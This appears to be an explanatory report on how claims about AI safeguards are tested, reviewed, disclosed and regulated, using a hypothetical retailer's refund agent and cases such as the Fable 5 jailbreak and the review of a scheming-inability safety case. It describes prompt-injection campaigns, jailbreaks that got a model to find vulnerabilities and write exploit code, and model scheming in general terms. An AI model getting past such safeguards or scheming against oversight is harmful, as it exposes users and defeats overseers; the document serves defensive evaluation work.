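Not all outside testers of the underlying model had the released version either. thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That difference makes the test stricter for a claim that the model can't automate AI research. Nobody could say whether it makes the test stricter or weaker for a claim about jailbreaks without testing both versions. thezvi also can't tell what results would have changed Anthropic's conclusions about the model's biological or cyber capabilities, though STREAM requires a report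 to state this.

These published figures show that Anthropic made a serious effort and found few jailbreaks, but not how many independent campaigns the current safeguards have withstood or what share of the blocked requests were harmless.

### Public, regulator and evaluator versions

Publishing everything on the list would help attackers. The most useful details for them are the wording of a successful attack, the method behind it, the kinds of input a filter misses, and the filter's scores, because these save them the work of finding an attack themselves. The evaluators in NTI's group may not share exact prompts, bypass methods or model-specific vulnerabilities even in their invitation-only meetings. The number of testers, the hours they worked and the number of successful attacks reveal much less.

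The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information into three tiers. The forum wrote the tiers for biology, but they also work for other safeguards.

| Version | Readers | What the forum puts there | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Purpose, general methods, testers' backgrounds, main findings, limitations | The claim, the hours and the counts |
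| Regulator | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers | Full threat model, detailed methods, detailed analysis | Results by campaign and a description of each repaired fault |
| Evaluator | The developer, the evaluator and, when appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, private datasets, training data | Attack emails, filter scores and any fault still open |

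In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues want the public report to give the type of attacker, the route to harm and the abilities that matter, whereas the forum's tiers reserve "fully specified" threat models for trusted readers. A developer can probably satisfy both. STREAM's example, a small group of novices with about $15,000, gives readers enough detail to judge the test without helping anyone make a weapon.

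A harder problem is that the forum lets the publication of several entries depend on the results, including the main findings and the names of the models tested. If a test reveals an exploitable weakness, the forum advises against publishing the findings until the weakness is fixed. This protects users but biases the public record. A company that tests ten systems, finds serious bypasses in three and publishes only the other seven reports will appear to have found no serious bypasses.

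The simplest remedy is to publish the number and severity of the withheld findings without the methods. McCaslin and colleagues instead suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the public report. The forum would also allow wider sharing of a vulnerability after it is repaired or after a preset time, such as 12 months. The preset time is the better rule for vulnerabilities that are never repaired.

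The forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, publishing the details of the test reveals little that could be misused. This reasoning doesn't apply to safeguards, because the model still has the ability. A developer that relies on safeguards therefore has a better reason to withhold its methods, so readers should insist even more on seeing the counts.

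### The refund agent's completed record

This is the retailer's version for its insurer, with invented results. The filter and the payment software have higher version numbers than in the first draft of the claim because the engineers repaired faults after the open stage. The record includes a line for the decision it should inform, an idea from the reporting template that NTI's group plans. The public version would leave out how far the attacks got, because that would show a thief which safeguards are weakest.

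| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 March to 31 August 2027, at most one in ten campaigns by the attacker below will lead the agent to pay out more than 200 pounds in total on one order without genuine staff approval. The filter will hold back at most one in 100 genuine complaints. Registered on 4 January 2027; only the version numbers have changed since |
| Attacker | Can program and has read published research on prompt injection; knows which safeguards exist; five accounts, 20 hours within two weeks, 500 pounds, no staff login; accepts losing the accounts |
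| System tested | Model 4.2 at "high" reasoning effort, instructions of 18 January, filter version 8, payment software release 32 |
| Differences from the live system | Dummy accounts and no internet access. Staff knew that some emails were tests, which may have made them more careful with approvals |
| Testers | Open stage: two outsiders and the retailer's engineers, two weeks, full access. Counted stage: 36 other outsiders, one campaign each, 711 hours in total, 80 pounds an hour plus a bonus for any theft |
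| Procedure and scoring | One campaign is one trial. Testers chose their own attacks and had the findings of the open stage. A program read the payment accounts, and two people checked its records against the logs |
| Results | No theft in 30 counted campaigns. The filter stopped every email in 12, the agent declined in 13, and the payment software rejected a request in five. One tester fell ill after 11 hours. The upper bound is 9.5% with that campaign and 9.8% without it |
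| Positive controls | Testers broke three of three copies with an easy fault and two of three with a hard one |
| Fixes and retests | The open stage produced four successful attacks, one of them through an approval that no member of staff had given. Engineers repaired all four faults. The two outsiders then attacked the repairs for two days without success |
| Harmless requests blocked | Four of 1,000 genuine complaints; upper bound 0.9% |
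| Known gaps | Thieves with more accounts or more time; dishonest staff; emails in languages other than English; techniques published after February 2027; changes that the model's supplier does not announce |
| Argument | With 95% confidence, fewer than one in ten such campaigns succeed, if the shared briefing did not give all the testers the same blind spot and real thieves are no more capable than they were. In five campaigns only the payment software prevented a theft, so the claim rests mainly on its check that approvals are genuine |
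| Decision | Whether to run the agent for six months, with a pause after five refunds above 200 pounds in a day and a daily check of approvals by a clerk |

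## Who checks the evidence

The retailer wrote its record for an insurer, which has reason to be careful with it because the retailer chose the testers, scored the campaigns with its own program and wrote the argument. An outside reviewer can check this work without repeating all of it.

### How a reviewer works through a claim

The reviewer first checks the argument by asking whether the claim would follow if every result were correct. This catches claims that are broader than their evidence. For example, the refund agent's claim covers emails in any language, but the retailer tested only English ones, so it has to run some campaigns in other languages or narrow the claim.

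This mismatch is a defeater, meaning a specific reason why a piece of evidence or a step in the argument may not hold. "More testing would be better" is not a defeater because nobody could ever answer it. The reviewer lists every defeater she can find and notes what would settle it:

| Defeater for the refund agent's claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The claim covers emails in any language, but the tests were in English | Campaigns in other languages, or a narrower claim |
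| Staff knew that some emails were tests and may have checked approvals more carefully | Fake requests on days when staff don't expect them |
| Two people spent only two days attacking the repaired faults, including the one that let through a false approval | A longer attack on the approval check |
| All the testers had the same briefing | A tester who hasn't read it |
| The supplier may have changed the model since the tests | A comparison of the live model with the tested one |

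Next, she inspects the raw results. One unrecorded theft would disprove the claim, so she shouldn't rely on a sample of the payment records. If one of the 30 is wrong and she checks six at random, she has an 80% chance of missing it. The payment records are quick to read, so she can check them all and sample only the email logs, which take longer. The logs might show that a mail server rejected some of the emails before they reached the filter, so those campaigns tested very little. She can also compare the testers' invoices with the list of campaigns. A thirty-seventh invoice would mean that the retailer had left a campaign off the list.

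Repeating some of the tests can reveal results that depended on luck or on an unrecorded setting. The obvious emails to resend are those from the five campaigns in which only the payment software prevented a theft. The model's answers vary, so she should send each email several times.

New attacks can find weaknesses that all the original testers missed. But each campaign costs 1,600 pounds, so she can't afford many, and three new campaigns would have only a 27% chance of producing a theft if the true rate were 10%. She would do better to aim the new campaigns at the defeaters, perhaps by hiring a Polish speaker who hasn't seen the briefing.

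Finally, she checks that the retailer is running the system it tested. She can confirm this for the filter and the payment software from the version numbers and settings of the live software. For the rented model, she can send the same emails to the live system and compare its answers with those in the test logs. A clear difference suggests that the supplier has changed something, but similar answers don't rule out a change.

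### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published their assessment of Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that each reviewer spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

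The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. They then worked out which system, harm and decision the case covered, and traced ways the model could cause severe harm. Two of them each took a branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and criticised the other's list. The team also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment.

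DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Its tests were meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. The published list contains 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already raised. The reviewers complained that, for those 10, the company neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

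Some of the other defeaters concern scope. DeepMind's headline claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but its argument addresses only scheming during internal use. Others concern what the model would need to cause harm. A model with little awareness of its situation might find the information it needs in its prompt, and the software around it might combine steps that each look harmless. The reviewers modeled a deployed system as 11 components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model.

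They also searched for counterexamples to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after deploying bad code that sent millions of orders within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence about what a scheming model could do, but they show that one badly checked change can cause enormous damage without any stealth.

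The test results were less varied than they looked, because nine of the 11 tasks on situational awareness were versions of the same problem, in which the model had to realise that it needed to edit a configuration file. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability in real use. They did not quantify this support in their main findings, because the inputs would have been subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Likelihood ratios are easier to defend for the refund agent, where each campaign is a separate trial with a clear result.

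The review had limits. The reviewers do not list rerunning DeepMind's tests among their steps, although the company had made the tests public. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition. They also judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, though it may never have been meant to support one. Some of the gaps may therefore be in what DeepMind published and not in its internal work.

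The review team's recommendations for future reviews follow from these difficulties. Developers should state which decision the case supports, where the system's boundary lies, how long the case is valid and what evidence would overturn it. Reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for confirmation. They should also work out for themselves how the system could cause harm and which parts of the argument are weakest before reading the developer's answers. The team recommends several rounds of challenge and response. With closer contact with the developer, it could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

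Returning to the first notes at the end is also worthwhile. When the team did so, it found several doubts it had never followed up, including whether the case should have considered the model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability.

### Who pays, who chooses the tests and who may publish

A skilled reviewer may still go easy on a company that can end the contract or block the report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside organisations that test AI systems, addresses this in its AEF-1 standard. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio at the launch event, where the forum planned to release the standard. The current version is dated 4 December 2025.

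*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum conditions that AEF-1 sets for an independent evaluation. Evaluators need to be able to send the model open-ended queries and, ideally, examine its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how they present the results.

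SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it meets the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments for free. It discloses which arrangement applied and never accepts payment that depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report a favorable result, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

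Other proposals try to weaken that incentive. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on one client. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting and distributing the money as separate problems, which makes sense because a common fund would achieve little if the companies chose who received the money. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators, since people who keep returning to the same company may become too comfortable there.

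SecureBio chooses its own methods. It asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safeguards. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the tasks it has shared. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have trained on them. Developers receive only summary statistics, so they can't tune a model to particular questions.

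For results suitable for publication, SecureBio issues its own report or statement alongside the company's. Developers see the draft and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. These are good rules, but this is SecureBio's own account of them, and readers would have more reason to rely on it if an outsider had checked that SecureBio follows them.

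Adan and colleagues argue that independence also requires the ability to run tests, repeat them and keep doing so. In a 2025 exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. The tests ran on the lead institutes' platform, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. The automated graders were least reliable in Kiswahili. The Kenyan team might not have been able to check a result it doubted. Adan and colleagues warn that standards such as AEF-1 may overlook this requirement, because the organisations that drafted them mostly had the necessary resources already.

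For the refund agent, the insurer should choose and pay the reviewer, and can recover the fee through the premium. The contract should let the reviewer send her list of defeaters directly to the insurer.

### What the US and UK institutes test and publish

Governments can test models without depending on developers' fees. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release and publishes some of the findings, including recent results on how hard models are becoming to monitor. Institutes in several countries have also published advice for evaluators, which UK AISI summarises. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, recommends that evaluators explain why they designed a test and which contexts its results apply to.

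CAISI, the US centre that tested Anthropic's filters, also tests foreign models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Its parent agency, NIST, posted the findings.

In June, the press reported that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports that the administration stopped the publications. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the matter with Cairncross in a letter of 26 June, but the letter refers only to reports of the instruction, so it isn't separate confirmation.

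Publication did not stop completely. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the first reports of the instruction. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered content manipulation. The instruction was probably real, but either it was narrower than the headlines suggested or officials made exceptions for Chinese models. Either way, an institute independent of the companies was not free to decide what to publish.

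### What laws and codes require

A company can comply with most current AI laws without showing anyone outside the company that its safeguards withstand attack. The table separates four things a law might require: a description of the safeguards, a test of them, the test's results, and a check by an outsider.

| Law or code | Description | Adversarial test | Results | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
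| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Not by name | Yes, in signed test reports | For some systems | Due in August 2026; postponement proposed |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, for regulators | No | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, for regulators | Usually | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | None specified | Summary | No | In force since January 2026 |
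| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | None specified | Summary | No | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | None specified | Summary | Yearly audit | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Voluntary government test | No | Voluntary | In force |
| Bills in Congress | Varies | Government evaluations | Varies | Yes, by government | Not law |

The EU AI Act is the most explicit about adversarial testing. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk (the most capable general-purpose models) to conduct and document it. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include evaluation results and, where applicable, a detailed description of internal or external red teaming. The developer can therefore do all the testing itself. Regulators can request these documents, but Annex XII, which lists the information developers must give to companies that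 build on their models, does not include red-team results, so a retailer that rents a model would have to negotiate for them.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, to resist manipulation, including through inputs designed to cause mistakes. Annex IV requires test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a company needs to check the date for its own system. The refund agent does not appear to fall into any high-risk category.

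For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including lending, the provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes the assessment as external. Outside checks are stronger under the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the duties on general-purpose models. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, and to give those evaluators free access, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

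California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any. New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), it originally required audits as well, but that requirement was removed during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

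Illinois kept its audit requirement. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). WSGR Data Advisor describes the audit requirement as a first for a US state AI law. Cooley (2026) sees a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is true of processes, but the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. If the framework promises one week of red teaming, a company that did one week of poor red teaming could pass. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports, though developers must keep them for five years after they stop deploying the model.

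The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities but places no duty on developers. They may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. It mostly concerns what a model can do, so even a thorough test under it might reveal little about the safeguards on the public version.

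*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up government evaluations and let officials block a dangerous model. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding safety standards, so its evaluators could lack a fixed threshold to test against.

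### Objections to outside review

Outside review takes a lot of time and money. The DeepMind review took four person-months for a single round on one document, and a developer may replace its model before a second round is over. However, the reviewers report that many of the problems were visible on first reading, especially to the more experienced members. A few experts who read a case separately for a day or two could probably find a large share of its defeaters. The insurer should likewise choose a short review for the refund agent. Two weeks of a reviewer's time at the testers' rate would cost 6,400 pounds, more than the 4,500 pounds that the retailer might expect to lose to thieves in six months. Two days would cost 1,280 pounds and give the reviewer enough time to check the argument, the defeaters and the payment records.

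Developers also worry that reviewers will leak their secrets, and evaluators worry that developers will train on their tests. Illinois requires auditors to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. Secrecy rules can go too far, however. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment. When evidence has to stay confidential, the DeepMind reviewers want the developer to disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

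There may not be enough people qualified to check the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, lists extra expertise among the benefits of outside assessment, but yearly audits and new government evaluations would all draw on the same small group. Some of the DeepMind reviewers had never worked on a safety case before, and the team suggests training newcomers on a small case that others have already reviewed. This should help newcomers learn to read arguments, but it won't quickly produce people who can break a well-defended model. Without such people, a review can't try new attacks.

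Readers may also treat a review as proof of safety. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and still missed the fire hazard. A reviewer can reduce this risk by reporting what she checked and which defeaters remain, and by refusing to give a one-word verdict. After two days on the refund agent, her letter to the insurer might read:

> The payment records show no theft in any of the 30 counted campaigns, and the number of campaigns matches the testers' invoices. I did not repeat any tests, try new attacks or compare the live model with the tested one. The results do not support the claim for emails in languages other than English. The claim also depends on the approval check, which the retailer repaired after a successful attack and then retested for only two days. I would want a longer test of that check before insuring refunds above 200 pounds.

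## What to do when a bypass is found

A reviewer's letter describes a system as it was on the day she signed it. Customers, researchers and thieves keep probing the safeguards afterward, and one of them may find a bypass. Whoever made the safety claim then has to decide quickly how serious the bypass is, what to switch off, and whether the claim still stands. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had to make these decisions about Claude Fable 5 without an agreed process.

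### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version available only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said at launch that government testers, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. The company had also warned that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

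Within days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding reached US officials, and The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that at least five other companies also raised the alarm.

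Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 5:20 pm they sent an export control order, with 90 minutes to comply. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

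### Whether the bypass contradicted the claim

Anthropic had claimed at launch that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's jailbreak wasn't universal, so it didn't contradict the claim as worded. But "very broadly" and "a wide range" don't set a numerical threshold. If Anthropic had set one, as FAR.AI did with 75% of the requests in a domain, an outsider could have checked the finding against it.

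Anthropic went further and argued that the bypass barely counted as a failure. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this band of blocked requests a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it only gets requests within that margin past the classifiers, as Amazon's did.

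It is hard to know where the margin ends. In a later post listing what the classifiers should block, Anthropic treats finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models can also find them, and as high-risk if other widely available models can't. A classifier can hardly predict from a request to search code which kind the search will find. A technique that gets a search for easy flaws past the classifier might therefore also work for hard ones.

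Anthropic compared Fable with weaker models because it had claimed that Fable's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. So on these tasks, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

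Easy tasks can't show how much of the model's ability the bypass unlocked, because weaker models can do them too. A more informative test would use the bypass on vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the tasks in Amazon's report.

Security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* describes an open letter in which more than 100 security experts and technology executives argued that the models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding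 software flaws, and that the controls took tools away from defenders.

The officials' public replies were mostly about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to the account of his post in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Amodei refused and the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. Anthropic replied that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence, although it had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

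Other officials complained that Anthropic had released Fable before the government set up the clearinghouse described in its 2 June executive order, and that the company knew a jailbreak could occur. The order made that arrangement voluntary, and Anthropic had said openly that jailbreaks were likely. These complaints may be fair criticism of how Anthropic treated the government, but they don't show that the company's safety claim was false.

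The two sides had no shared rule for when to withdraw a model. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. That is probably right, since no developer can promise zero bypasses. But in the summary of its launch claim, Anthropic doesn't say what finding would make it withdraw the model. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports criticism from researchers and others in the industry that the US was regulating frontier models through emergency intervention.

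### What the 99% figure covers

The figure of over 99% applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic trained the classifier to block the behaviour described there, so the figure measures performance against a known attack. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases.

An attacker who keeps trying may still succeed even if 99% of attempts are blocked. Anthropic argues that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. Its monitoring might also detect someone sending the same attack repeatedly.

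The figure provides almost no evidence about other techniques. A classifier that recognises a kind of behaviour should stop some reworded versions of the attack, but only testing variants can show how many. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI's later search, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

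A broader filter may make a model safer, but by catching more harmless requests it may also make it harder for outsiders to find out what the model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, even before the suspension, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the older Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

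### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to give developers and governments a common way to describe a jailbreak. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

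An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that an expert has to sift for the few useful parts scores lower.
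- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

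If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works on everything. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for example when a fix is unlikely soon or when the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another open finding, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how severity on the scale depends on what other tools can already do. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, and so would the severity. A jailbroken model that finds the same flaw today scores CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

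If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline, also has zero capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. Anthropic was in a dispute about severity, so it had a strong interest in what counted as zero on its own scale, though that doesn't make the scale wrong.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but its scores run from zero to three and fall into two groups.

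| Group | What assessors score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks like those of the same model without safeguards |
| Severity | Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, with no redesign |
| Likelihood | Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
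| Likelihood | Ease of discovery | Needs a large budget, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Adding the two groups gives a final rating from low to critical. Keeping them separate until then is useful because a severe jailbreak that few people could find calls for a different response from a mild one that is widely shared on social media.

The two scales also use capability gain differently. On Anthropic's scale, a zero ends the scoring, and any higher score is added to the total. On the forum's scale, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a small gain can limit the rating of a jailbreak that is broad and easy to use. The forum also stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful. Developers should still address it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

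As Tom's Hardware describes the forum's capability scale, the same jailbreak can qualify for two different scores. A complete jailbreak of an old model earns the top score of three because it lets the model perform as if it had no safeguards. But it also earns a zero if newer tools can already do everything the old model can. Presumably the zero takes precedence, but the comment period ought to settle cases like this.

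### Weak points of the two scales

Both scales measure capability gain relative to what attackers can already get, and that baseline changes quickly. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run. The median cost of a successful run was 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra and 168 dollars for GPT-6.2 Astra.

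These models had their safeguards disabled. A jailbreak that unlocked the same ability in the public version would be a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol today. Once anyone can download a model with that ability, the same jailbreak would score zero, even though the network would be no safer.

The Log4Shell example hides this problem because defenders knew about the flaw and could scan for it by the time the score fell to zero. The score falls in the same way when a dangerous ability spreads and nobody has a defence. A rating should therefore come with its date and the models used for comparison, and the assessor should note whether a low score is due to defenders having caught up or only to the ability having spread.

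A scale doesn't have to use a moving baseline. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from the AI security group 0DIN that depends on how widely a technique works and how much prohibited content it produces:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × average fidelity of the output)

A technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. Its score rises if it starts working on more vendors' models. The formula's weakness is that it doesn't measure whether the output helps anyone, so widely available instructions could score as highly as ones that are unavailable elsewhere.

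The choice of scorer matters most near the bottom of Anthropic's scale. An assessor who gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain rates it CJS-0, even if it is public, easy and broad, while one who gives it a single point must also add its high scores for those three traits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers usually grade reports about their own models and have reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. Both support Anthropic's scale but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert.

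Both scales also cover only cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company's own assessments found Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, but neither scale can rate a jailbreak that unlocks that help. 0DIN's scale can, because it includes chemical and biological threats (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). None of these scales is much use for rating an unapproved refund. The retailer would do better to follow Microsoft's advice, summarised in Kumari's *Explained*, and judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique.

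### A procedure for operators

Suppose a security researcher tells the retailer in May 2027 that she got a 900-pound refund from its agent without staff approval. The retailer could handle her report in seven steps, which other operators could also use.

1. Receive the report. A named person acknowledges it within a day and asks for the email, the order number and the time. This works only if the retailer still has its logs. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks.
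2. Reproduce the bypass on a copy with the same versions and settings as the live agent, using dummy accounts. A few failed attempts don't justify closing the report. If the attack works one time in five, ten attempts will all fail about 11% of the time.
3. Rate it. The retailer needs to know how much money one attack can take, how often the attack works, and how many people could already know about it.
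4. Limit the harm. The retailer can stop the agent from requesting refunds above 200 pounds and have staff issue them by hand. It should also search the logs for earlier uses, because the researcher may not have been the first to find the attack.
5. Fix the cause. If the payment software accepted a forged approval, the engineers should repair that check. Teaching the filter to recognise the researcher's email would leave the check open to the next one.
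6. Test the repair with the reported attack, with variants, and with new attacks by someone who knows how the repair works.
7. Amend or withdraw the claim, and tell everyone who relies on it.

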